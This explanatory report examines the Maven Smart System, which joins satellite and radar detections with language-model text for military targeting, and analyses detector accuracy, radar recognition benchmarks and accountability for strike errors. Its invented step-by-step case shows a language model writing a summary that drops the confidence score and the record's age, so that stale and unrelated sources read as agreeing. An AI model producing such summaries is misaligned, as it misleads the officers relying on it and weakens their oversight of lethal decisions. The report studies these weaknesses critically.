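# Satellite and Radar Detection Combined with Language-Model Reports in Military Targeting, and Who Answers for Errors

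## What a combined targeting interface is and where it came from

A combined targeting interface is a single screen that shows detections from several sensors alongside text from a language model, and that military staff use to propose and approve strikes. The best documented example is the Maven Smart System (Maven), which the American data company Palantir builds for the US military. US forces used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

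An officer who opens Maven sees a map. The fullest public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Software draws yellow boxes around possible targets in live satellite or drone video. The officer can select a boxed object, see which aircraft or other weapons are within reach, and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, while an algorithm ranks the options. The officer can order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen. Other tools let users ask questions in ordinary language about documents and detections. The interface also holds data on where friendly forces and civilian populations are. CSIS does not describe map markings for individual protected sites, so it is unclear whether an officer considering a target would see at a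 glance that the building next to it is a school.

CSIS assembled this account from Defense Department demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents, press reports and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. These sources are good evidence of what functions exist but weaker evidence of how well those functions work, because much of the material comes from the people who built, bought or sold the system.

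### The stages of targeting

Armed forces choose targets by a procedure that predates this software. The US doctrine manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the procedure into six phases that may overlap and repeat. NATO has its own manual, the *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2017).

In the US procedure, the commander first states what the operation should achieve, which kinds of target have priority and what actions the force may take against them. Intelligence staff then study the enemy as a set of systems, such as an air defence network or a fuel supply, and look for the parts whose loss would matter most. They open an electronic folder for each candidate target. Its central item is the target record, a database entry listing what the site is, where it is and why it may be attacked. A board then validates the candidate by checking that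 an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a force may fire). Validated targets go on the target list.

Intelligence agencies can also vet a candidate target before validation, which means checking that the site has the function listed in its record. Vetting is optional under the doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intend it for targets that staff could easily mischaracterise or that may also serve civilians, and advise against vetting every target because the agencies could not handle the workload.

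Alongside the target list, staff keep a no-strike list of places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies. The regional commander approves this list, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), and staff store it in a national database with other intelligence on sites. A school may lose its protection and become a lawful target if the enemy stores weapons there. Under the same instruction, commands should make sure before a strike that the imagery behind their estimate of civilian harm is no more than 90 days old. The commander may extend this limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. The limit does not require anyone to update the database entries, so a target's record can be old even when its imagery is recent.

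Next, specialists work out which weapons, and how many, would do the intended damage to each target, and they estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property. A military lawyer advises the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement throughout the process, which has no separate legal phase. The commander then approves, rejects or amends a ranked list of targets, and units receive their orders. If the expected civilian harm exceeds set criteria, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The unit that flies the mission plans it in detail and checks the target's identity and location again. After the strike, analysts assess the damage and the commander decides whether to attack again.

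That sequence is for planned targets. When a target appears during the current day's operations, staff use a compressed version called dynamic targeting, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The same standards of diligence apply in principle, but the doctrine accepts that staff may know less about such a target before they attack it.

Maven does far more in some of these stages than in others. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), an analysis of the system's use at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, identifies three core functions: generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing strike damage. CSIS adds a fourth, the order to strike. The commander's aims come from outside the software, and the only legal work CSIS attributes to Maven's language models concerns the rules for sharing intelligence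 with allies. Much of the time Maven saves is between stages. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work had previously taken eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand.

### The sensors and the models

Optical satellites photograph the ground in reflected sunlight, often in infrared bands as well as visible colours. Their pictures resemble ordinary aerial photographs, so an analyst can recognise a runway or a row of lorries without training in the physics of imaging. They cannot photograph the ground through cloud or in darkness. A satellite passes over a given place only at intervals, so the picture on the screen may be hours or months old.

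Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from a satellite or aircraft and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. An ordinary radar would produce very coarse images from orbit because, with a wavelength of 3 centimetres and an antenna 5 metres long, its beam would be about 3.6 kilometres wide at a distance of 600 kilometres. SAR records echoes from many points along its path and combines them in a computer, as if one very long antenna had received them all. This gives a resolution along the path of about half the real antenna's length, or 2.5 metres here, and keeping the beam on one spot for longer makes it finer. The image is a map of echo strength. Metal edges look bright, smooth ground looks dark, tall buildings seem to lean towards the sensor, and a grainy pattern called speckle covers everything. People need training to read these images, and software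 trained on photographs does not automatically work on them.

Computer vision is software that has learned from many labelled images to find and name objects in new ones. Each result, called a detection, marks one object and gives its place, a time, a label such as "vehicle", and a score for how strongly the image fits that label. Whoever sets the minimum score can reduce misses by lowering it, but this brings more false alarms. The software appeals to the military because it can process large volumes of imagery. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. In Maven, people can confirm or correct the labels. But a label describes an object's appearance, and a building's outline seldom shows who is inside.

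A language model is trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so learns to summarise, answer questions and draft reports. Maven has used Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections, pick out patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that officials put the amount of text read across Maven at about 6 million pages a day. Generated text can be harder to check than a computer-vision detection, which points to a patch of an image that someone can look at again. A generated sentence may combine several documents, and a reader has to trace each claim back to its source.

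### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, in which software proposes targets and a person selects them. An autonomous weapon, in the usual sense, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A drone that circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects is a standard example. Defense Department policy still requires people to select all targets, Defense One reports. Palantir also says that people are responsible for choosing and authorising targets, according to heise online's *Palantir*, a German news report on the system.

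Both assurances concern who formally chooses the targets. An officer who studies the imagery and rejects half the proposals has chosen the targets, and so has an officer who accepts the top-ranked option every time. Both cases fall into the same legal category, although the first officer would catch far more mistakes.

Accounts also differ on how directly the language model is involved in choosing targets. Defense One, citing Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, reports that Claude does not directly recommend targets and works more like a sophisticated interface that coordinates other modules. CSIS describes a March 2026 Palantir post in which a language-model assistant read detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. These accounts are compatible if the assistant advises on what to do about objects that other software has already found. Even then, its advice could influence which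 objects an officer pursues.

### From drone video to a permanent programme

The Pentagon launched Project Maven, the wider programme behind the system, in April 2017. US drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and the project was meant to have software review it first. General Jack Shanahan directed the project, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, ran the daily work. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson described much of Cukor's effort as an attempt to bypass the intelligence branch and deliver AI directly to the officers who conduct operations. The Maven Smart System grew out of that aim, which helps explain why finding a target and ordering a strike are done on the same screen.

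Google, an early technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against military work. Palantir joined shortly afterwards and became the main industrial partner. In May 2024 it won a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract was worth $480 million, according to heise online, and the Pentagon added $750 million a year later. NATO has used its own version since 2025.

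Language models were added late to a system that already worked without them. In 2023 Palantir published a demonstration of an analyst consulting an AI assistant about a battlefield, but the scenario was imagined and the functions were only planned. In November 2024 the company announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Anthropic was the first of the leading AI developers to put its models there. The arrangement broke down in 2026, when Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude and removed its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Claude within six months, and Anthropic went to court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS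 could not establish which of them, if any, would run inside Maven. A test of Claude may therefore reveal little about the model an officer uses a year later.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own line in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. He also moved its oversight to Stanley's office. The department asked for 2.3 billion dollars for the 2027 fiscal year for Maven and a companion battle-management system. Eight days before the deadline, Harper (2026) wrote in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Feinberg had directed the change of status, but did not report that it had happened.

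James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by late September, and attributed the growth to the Iran war. On 1 October the Marine Corps extended access from selected commands to the whole service. These totals are weak evidence about targeting, because many accounts may have nothing to do with strikes. Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among its newer uses. Marines now also file routine situation reports through it.

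Other countries are buying the system too. Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026) reported that Poland signed for it in November 2026. The contract runs for five years and costs about 300 million dollars, according to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026), a Romanian report that also lists Ukraine as a user. Poland's defence minister said the servers and data would stay under the Polish forces' control. The Dutch army, by contrast, wants a European alternative to Palantir's software by 2028.

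Every force that adopts such an interface faces the same uncertainties. It is unclear how reliable the output is when detections, old database entries and generated text appear together on one screen, and how much people still check a recommendation before it becomes an order, now that the steps follow one another so quickly. It is also unclear who answers for the harm when a recommendation is wrong. This question became pressing early in the Iran war, after a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab.

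## How detections, records and generated text are joined: official descriptions and demonstrations

Cameron Stanley's demonstration at a Palantir event in March 2026 is the clearest public view of Maven's targeting steps. He started from an object the software had detected, moved on to a way of attacking it, and pointed to combat footage of a strike. Briefly's *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven*, an aggregator's extract from a press account, quotes him describing the user's part as "Left click, right click, left click". The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reports that his scenario concerned targets in the Middle East.

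A demonstration like this cannot show how often the functions fail, because the presenter picks the example. Measuring an error rate would require many cases with known correct answers, including objects the software missed. The audience also sees one person give full attention to one target, while a user on a real shift may face a long queue. The demonstration does not show which checks users skip under that pressure. If three clicks are enough, a user can reach a strike order without opening the original image or the target record.

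Official statements and company documents describe more of the path that the data takes before and during those clicks.

### From image to map object

For several years, two Pentagon bodies ran separate halves of the system. CSIS reports that from 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produced the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office, which Stanley now heads, paid for Maven's licences and managed its text functions. An error can therefore arise when the two halves are combined, even if each works as its office intended.

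Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, described how analysts use computer vision in a June 2026 talk reported by MeriTalk, a government-technology news site. Analysts first run the software over images and use the results to decide which ones to look at. They then work out what the marked objects mean. A missed object may do more harm than a false alarm at this stage, because a false alarm still gets an analyst's attention, while analysts may never look at an image with nothing marked.

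NGA stores analysts' conclusions as structured observations, which are entries in a fixed format that people and software can search. It also feeds them back into its AI systems and wants to convert more of them into training labels. In a press meeting transcribed in Defense Writers Group (2024), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, worried that labelling takes extra time from the same analysts. If hurried analysts confirm wrong labels, the next detector will be trained on their mistakes.

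Whitworth also said that computer vision makes detections and "sometimes renders automatic findings and text". So a sentence about an image may have no human author even before a language model is involved.

Detections then leave the agency and feed several other platforms, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. NGA (2024) told military users that they could use its computer vision directly through Maven. The agency did not specify whether an analyst checks each detection before it goes out, so Maven's users may be the first to check it.

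In Maven, a detection becomes an entry in a database structure Palantir calls the Ontology. Blaze Media, a conservative American outlet, describes Maven's version as a set of objects, properties and links. A lorry in an image becomes an object. Its position, time, label and score are properties, and links tie it to a site, a military unit or a written report. Analysts work with these entries instead of the raw images. In a paper on the product, Palantir says the Ontology models an organisation's decisions as well as its data, so the same entry can presumably hold a proposed strike and its approval.

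A detection gets most of its meaning from the data linked to it. Defense One reports that Maven generates targets by cross-referencing open sources with closed ones, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's military databases. US Central Command's installation of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. Linking a detection to a target record implies that the object belongs to the site and that the site is still what the record describes. An analyst might make that link, or software might make it because two sets of coordinates are close together. The published descriptions do not explain which rules Maven applies when linking detections to records.

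### What the language model reads

A language model's training ends before anyone uses it, so other software has to supply facts about new imagery. Usually, a user types a question and the model converts it into a request in a fixed format, such as "all launcher detections within 20 kilometres of this town since Monday". A conventional database program runs the request and returns the matching entries as text, and the model writes its answer from them. Engineers call the model's request to another program a "tool call" and the fetching of stored material "retrieval".

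An answer can mislead even when every entry is right. If the detector labeled a launcher "large vehicle", a search for launchers will not return it, and the model may generate a report that there are none.

In Maven, the layer that connects language models to the rest of the software is Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). CSIS lists three of its tools from unpublished company documents:

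- Maven Threads works on documents that users upload. An analyst could load twenty interrogation reports and ask which of them mention a certain bridge. A twenty-first report that contradicts the others plays no part in the answer if nobody uploaded it.
- Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants, or agents, equipped with an organisation's own information and tools. An agent is a language model set up to work through several steps and call other programs along the way.
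- Maven Logic lets people who do not write code build, test and release functions that rely on a language model. A staff officer might build one that turns each new detection into a two-line description. Colleagues who read those lines would depend on instructions they may never have seen.

In March 2026, Palantir published two examples of an agent receiving detections from outside systems. One is the drone-sensor case described earlier. In the other, an external AI system detected objects, Maven imported the results, and users could ask an agent about them in ordinary language. AFCEA reports that the integrations came out of an industry day held by NATO's Maven task force in November 2025. ThreatCluster, an automated news digest and a weak source, identifies one of the outside systems as satellite-image software from Safran.AI.

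The agent received detections in both examples. As described, it reads the word "launcher", a score and some coordinates, so it cannot notice if the object in the picture has too few axles. However, Claude and its main rivals accept images as well as text, so a user or developer could pass the picture itself to the model.

A detailed account of such tools in wartime comes from logistics. During the Iran war, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, put data specialists on its operations floor, where they built about 33 applications inside Maven in the first two weeks. They had to deliver a first version of each within 24 hours, and about half remain in use. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* takes this account, including all the figures, from an interview that the command's chief data and AI officer gave to the news site DefenseScoop.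 One application picked out State Department cables likely to affect the command's work and summarised them. It could wrongly leave out a relevant cable, and a one-day deadline leaves little time to measure how often that happens.

### One invented detection, step by step

The case in the table is invented, including its numbers and wording. The order of the steps follows the descriptions by CSIS, NGA and Defense One.

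A radar satellite images a walled compound before dawn. A lorry carrying a folded drilling mast stands in the yard. A rocket unit used the compound until 2019 and a water company has used it since, but the target record was last updated in 2017.

| Step | Who or what acts | What the step adds | What drops from view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image received | Satellite and processing software | A radar picture with a time and coordinates | Colour, and everything that happened before and after the pass |
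| Object detected | Computer vision | A box, the label "missile launcher" and a score of 0.78 | The second-best label, "crane lorry", and the rest of the yard |
| Label checked | An imagery analyst | A confirmation | How long the analyst looked, and any doubt |
| Map object created | Maven's database software | An entry with properties, and a yellow box on the map | The pixels, unless someone opens the image |
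| Entry linked to other intelligence | Matching software or an analyst | The record "rocket unit, vehicle storage", and a two-week-old report of rocket vehicles in the district | The record's date, which is now one click away |
| Entry summarised | Language model | "A missile launcher is at the rocket unit's storage site, consistent with recent reporting of movement." | The score, the record's date, and the fact that the report never mentioned this compound |
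| Strike options ranked | Recommendation algorithm | An armed drone 12 minutes away, then a jet 25 minutes away | Courses of action outside the list, such as waiting for a daylight photograph |
| Decision | An officer with authority to strike, advised by a lawyer | An approval or a rejection | The reasons, unless the officer writes them down |

Every phrase in the model's sentence has a source, but only the detection is about this lorry. The record describes the site as it was in 2017 and the report describes the district, yet the sentence reads as though several sources agree.

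The old record is more harmful than it seems. In a hypothetical example, a detector correctly marks 80 of every 100 launchers and wrongly marks 5 of every 100 other large vehicles. At a working rocket base where half the large vehicles are launchers, 80 of every 85 marks would be right, or 94 per cent. At a water depot where one large vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, 1,000 vehicles would produce 8 correct marks and about 50 false ones, so only 14 per cent would be right. The detector is equally accurate at both sites, so which percentage applies depends on whether the record is still true. The summary omits the record's date, which would prompt an officer to check.

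The officer could still catch the mistake by opening the record or the image, or by requesting a new photograph. According to some descriptions, Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike places in blue, but it would outline the water depot only if someone had put the depot on the no-strike list.

Having everything on one screen makes such checks quicker. In a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor said that before these technologies people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The interface improves human review if users use the time they save to open records and images, but weakens it if they use that time to handle more targets.

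### The "machine-generated" label

NGA labels some of its output as machine-made. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth described a template that goes around each such product and carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). A matrix on the template shows whether a machine interpreted the image or sent out the product, and software fills in these details for each product. A spokesperson said the agency could not release a picture of the template or its full wording.

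Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were looking at, so that they could ask further questions. The label can serve that purpose only while it stays attached to the text. If a language model writes a new paragraph from the text inside the template, the new paragraph will not include the template. To preserve the label, the software would have to store it in the database entry, pass it to the model with the text, and display it beside the new paragraph regardless of what the model wrote. Neither Breaking Defense nor CSIS mentions such a mechanism in Maven.

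The warning is most likely to disappear in short documents for senior readers. Officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report from October 2026 that cites someone to whom Palantir had demonstrated Maven. A page that condenses thirty intelligence products has no obvious place for thirty matrices. Links would help, because a reader can follow them back to the origin. Transportation Command's data now reaches Central Command's dashboard through shared links instead of slides and emails, The Vanguard USA reports.

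Partly automated products are harder to mark. Whitworth described the template as a sign that no human hands had touched the product. If an analyst confirms a detection with a click, the product may no longer qualify for the template, even though a machine did nearly all the interpretation. The matrix may cover such cases, but NGA has not released its categories.

### Whether Claude suggested targets

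Accounts differ on Claude's part in the Iran war. *The Washington Post*, as quoted by Defense One, reported that AI tools were helping to "pick targets". Summarising the *Post*'s reporting for the news site Capital Brief, McNamee wrote that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was providing real-time targeting and target prioritisation. The BBC's sources went further, saying that officials organised satellite imagery and drone footage in Maven, and that the data then went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets.

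These reports conflict with Defense One's view that Claude only coordinates other modules. The outlet also calls Claude an add-on, partly because AIP provided access to other AI models before Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks. That earlier access doesn't show what Claude did once it was on those networks.

Part of the conflict comes from loose wording. The *Post*'s phrase covers "AI tools" in general, which would include the detectors and the algorithm that ranks strike options, and McNamee's sentence is about Maven as a whole. The BBC report does name Claude, but "identifying potential military targets" could describe several jobs. Claude might have identified objects in images, which would make it a detector in its own right, or it might equally have only searched existing detections for those that matched an officer's question.

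Even the second can amount to recommending targets. An officer who asks an agent which of 200 detections matter most, and gets ten back, will probably look at those ten first and may never reach the rest. Defense One could therefore be right about the system's design and still understate the model's influence. The BBC's evidence is limited too, because most of its sources are anonymous and the report does not make clear which of them had watched the target work being done. On balance, the public evidence supports the view that Claude helped to narrow down candidates, but not the stronger claim that it chose what to bomb. If Maven keeps prompts and replies, those records could settle the matter.

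### The model in Maven now

By October 2026 Maven was probably using models from OpenAI and xAI for its language functions, although accounts differ on when it stopped using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said on 10 September that all of the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

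On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter, among them former defence officials and contractors, said that the department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven.

Both versions could be true if Maven's main assistants had switched while some older functions still used Claude. Two people told Reuters in March that multiple prompts and workflows in Maven were built with Anthropic's tools, and one of them said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, in a report carried by CNA as *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. Different services may also have switched at different times. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports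 that a Marine Corps colonel said as early as 20 March that the corps would not use Claude in Maven.

Changing the model can alter what officers read even when the screen looks the same. Engineers usually refine a prompt, the written instructions given to a model, by watching how one particular model responds. Another model given the same prompt and entries may order a list differently or leave out a caveat that the old one kept. Michael cited users' preferences and speed as signs of success, but neither measures accuracy, and his published remarks do not mention a comparison of the models on targeting work.

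### NATO's version

NATO bought its own Maven system on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish article based on Reuters, reports that the system draws on satellites, radar and other sensors, and that NATO declared it fully ready in June 2026. Like the American system, it uses language models, according to AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025). The Joint Warfare Centre, which runs NATO exercises, called the software's use in the exercise Steadfast Duel 2025 a crucial step towards full operational capability.

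Who controls the system may affect who can investigate an error. Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, told Reuters that customers have full operational control and decide whether the company's staff help run the software. A NATO headquarters that runs Maven without those staff would need its own people to trace a bad recommendation back through the links, prompts and detections.

Many companies may also contribute to one map in NATO's version. AFCEA reports that the director of NATO's Maven task force said the alliance was about to announce ten more prototypes connected to the system, chosen from 425 applications. Any of these products that detects objects has its own training images and scoring method, so a score of 0.8 from one company's detector may not mean the same as 0.8 from another's. An agent that reads both scores cannot see this difference from the numbers alone.

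In the United States, NGA began a trial scheme in 2024 to accredit computer-vision models. Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that he would expect any formal judgement about imagery on a Defense Department system to rely on an accredited model. NGA said at the launch that the scheme evaluates how developers build and test a model. An accredited detector can still do badly on terrain, weather or vehicles that its tests did not include.

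## Tests of computer vision on satellite and radar images

Researchers test a detector on images whose contents they already know. In public tests, good detectors often score above 90 per cent when the test images resemble the training images, and much lower when the terrain or viewing angle changes. Maven's detectors are classified, and the best-known comparison between them and human analysts dates from 2024.

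### From pixels to a score

The software receives an image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. A neural network runs many small filters over this grid. The early filters pick out edges and bright points, and later ones combine these into larger patterns, such as a long rectangle with a row of wheels. The network then proposes many boxes and calculates a score in each box for every label in its training set. Each box keeps its highest-scoring label. Several boxes usually cover the same object, so a clean-up step removes all but the highest-scoring one. Finally, the software discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold.

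During training, software compares the boxes the network draws with boxes people have drawn on many images, and adjusts the network's filters to reduce the difference. SpaceNews reported in May 2024 that Project Maven had relied on contractors for this labelling for years.

A confidence score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right only if the detector is calibrated, so that about nine in ten detections with that score are correct. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but gave a confidence score of 90 per cent, according to Air Force Times. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, blamed the training data.

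A detector's precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and its recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Suppose an area holds 100 launchers. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, a detector marks 120 objects, of which 80 are launchers, so its recall is 80 per cent and its precision is 67 per cent. At 0.8, it marks 55 objects, of which 50 are launchers, so its precision rises to 91 per cent but its recall falls to 50 per cent. The lower threshold is suitable when an analyst will check every detection, and the higher one when detections go quickly into a list of proposed targets.

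Researchers usually summarise all this in one number, mean average precision (mAP). They calculate precision at many levels of recall, average the results, and then average again across types of object. A common variant, mAP50, counts a box as correct if its label is right and its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors working outside their training conditions, criticises the field's reliance on mAP. A low value does not show whether the detector missed objects, mislabelled them or drew the boxes in the wrong place. Nor does mAP measure calibration, which matters to an officer relying on a confidence score on a screen.

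### Why radar images are harder to read

Speckle arises because each pixel of a SAR image covers a patch of ground with many small reflecting surfaces, such as stones or leaves. Their echoes overlap, reinforcing one another in some patches and partly cancelling in others. Averaging several images of the same place reduces speckle but also blurs small objects.

Tall objects seem to lean in radar images, an effect called layover, because radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return. The top of a tower is closer than its base to a sensor looking down from the side, so the echo from the top arrives first. The ground behind the tower appears as a black shadow because no pulse reaches it. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how both effects interfere with recognition. In its images of a factory site, shadows from buildings and trees could hide a parked vehicle,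 while trees in woodland added their own echoes on top of the vehicle's.

A vehicle's appearance in radar images also changes sharply with the viewing angle. A flat metal panel facing the radar returns a strong echo, but after a small turn most of the pulse bounces away from the sensor. The same lorry can therefore produce quite different patterns of bright points from two directions. Its appearance depends on both the direction from which the sensor views it and the depression angle, which is how steeply the sensor points down.

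### Radar tests in new places and at new angles

For more than 25 years, MSTAR, a US collection showing ten military vehicles, was the standard test of vehicle recognition in SAR images. Neural networks now score about 99 per cent on it, but most of its public images come from one grassy location, and the vehicle is always in the centre of the image.

Liu and colleagues built a harder collection by flying a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory site, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil, at four depression angles. They tested ten classifiers, which only have to name a vehicle in a small image cropped around it, and six detectors, which also have to find it. The table gives the best result in each test.

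| What differed between training and test images | Best classifier, accuracy (%) | Best detector, mAP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing systematic (random split) | 96.4 | 95.5 |
| Terrain: trained on sandstone and bare soil, tested in city, factory and woodland | 33.6 | 37.2 |
| Depression angle: trained at 15°, tested at 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1 | 33.5 |
| Direction: trained on one sixth of the circle, tested on the rest | 29.0 | 28.7 |
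| Radar wavelength band | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| Polarisation (the orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6 | 75.3 |

Changing the wavelength band lowered the score only slightly, while changing the terrain or angle lowered it by more than half. The table overstates the performance a buyer can expect, because it shows the best detector for each test, chosen after the results were known, and a buyer has to choose one beforehand. SARATR-X scored highest of the six detectors on the random split but lowest on new terrain, at 20.4.

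The software had to choose among 40 vehicle types, many of them similar, so these figures do not mean that it overlooked two thirds of the vehicles. Random guessing would be right only 2.5 per cent of the time. A system that only has to separate lorries from cars should do better. But the drone flew at no more than 400 metres, and its radar resolved details of 12 to 15 centimetres. Liu and colleagues note that public satellite collections have resolutions coarser than a metre, which makes vehicles hard to find and identify in complex scenes.

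*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya 2026), a later single-author preprint, helps to explain the losses. Shaya trained a network on the sandstone and bare-soil images. It correctly identified the vehicle in 96.8 per cent of held-back images from those places, but in only 22.8 per cent of images from the other three. Both tests used the same network and training images, so a shortage of training data alone cannot explain the gap. The 96.8 per cent figure may also be too high. Shaya points out that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts one image of such a pair in the training set and the other in the test set.

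Shaya then blacked out the vehicles and trained the network on what remained. On MSTAR it correctly identified the type of 73.3 per cent of the missing vehicles, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On the newer collection's random split, it identified 63.3 per cent. The network could use the ground around each vehicle as a clue to its type. In new places the background was misleading, and hiding it instead of the vehicle raised accuracy from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent. If a force's training images of a launcher all came from one base, its detector might partly be recognising the base.

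Early training on more radar data did not eliminate the reliance on background. SARATR-X was trained on about 180,000 SAR images before Shaya adapted it to the task, yet it relied on the background more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs.

Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and found that accuracy fell as the test angle moved further from the training angles. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

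An incomplete training set produced a different error. Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but showed it the other ten only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network then correctly identified 9 per cent of the test images of those ten types, compared with 22.4 per cent when it had trained on no images of any type at the test angle. It labelled nearly 90 per cent of them as one of the 30 better-covered types. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, although the published results count only labels and do not include the network's confidence scores. A military system could similarly label an enemy vehicle that satellites have rarely photographed as a familiar type.

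Shaya suggests a simple safeguard. The sensor's angle is always recorded, so software can compare it with the angles in the training set and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. The CSIS and Defense One accounts of Maven's interface do not mention such a warning.

### Optical tests

Detectors for ordinary satellite photographs have far more training images than radar detectors do, and there is strong evidence that some of them still work well in new settings. *LEVIRDet* (2026) introduced a collection of about a million examples in 159 categories and tested a detector trained on it against collections it had never used. On four of these, its mean average precision (mAP) was between 73.6 and 83.6. An important difference from military use is that nobody in these tests was trying to hide the objects.

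Results are weaker for open-vocabulary detectors, which search for any object a user names in text. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) measured them by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. The best model reached 0.53 on DIOR, where the objects are prominent. A detector with 53 per cent precision and 53 per cent recall would get the same score. Scores were lower on FAIR1M, which requires detectors to distinguish between similar types of vehicle, ship and building, and on xView, where many objects are less than 20 pixels across. A military search for one model of launcher among similar lorries is more like these two tests than like DIOR.

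*Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that the images in DOTAv2, a standard collection, come mostly from certain places and dates. If a detector fails on pictures from another country, it is hard to tell whether the buildings, the season or the light caused the failure.

A change of sensor alone can make a model less accurate, because different sensors record different brightness values for the same surface. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) describes a model that lost much of its accuracy this way on images from the Kanyini satellite. The model was mapping clouds and floods, so the loss may be larger or smaller for vehicles. Some radar researchers also test across dates. The images used in *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) show nine vehicle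 types in March and July 2022, but two dates are too few to separate the effect of season from everything else that changed.

### What is public about Maven's accuracy

The most quoted figures comparing Maven with people come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article from that April, cited Bloomberg as finding that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, Maven about 60 per cent, and Maven in snow only 30 per cent. In March 2026 Air Force Times attributed the figures to Pentagon data in the Bloomberg report, but it applied them to "objects" in general and widened snow to bad weather or poor visibility. It also put them in the present tense, although they were at least two years old.

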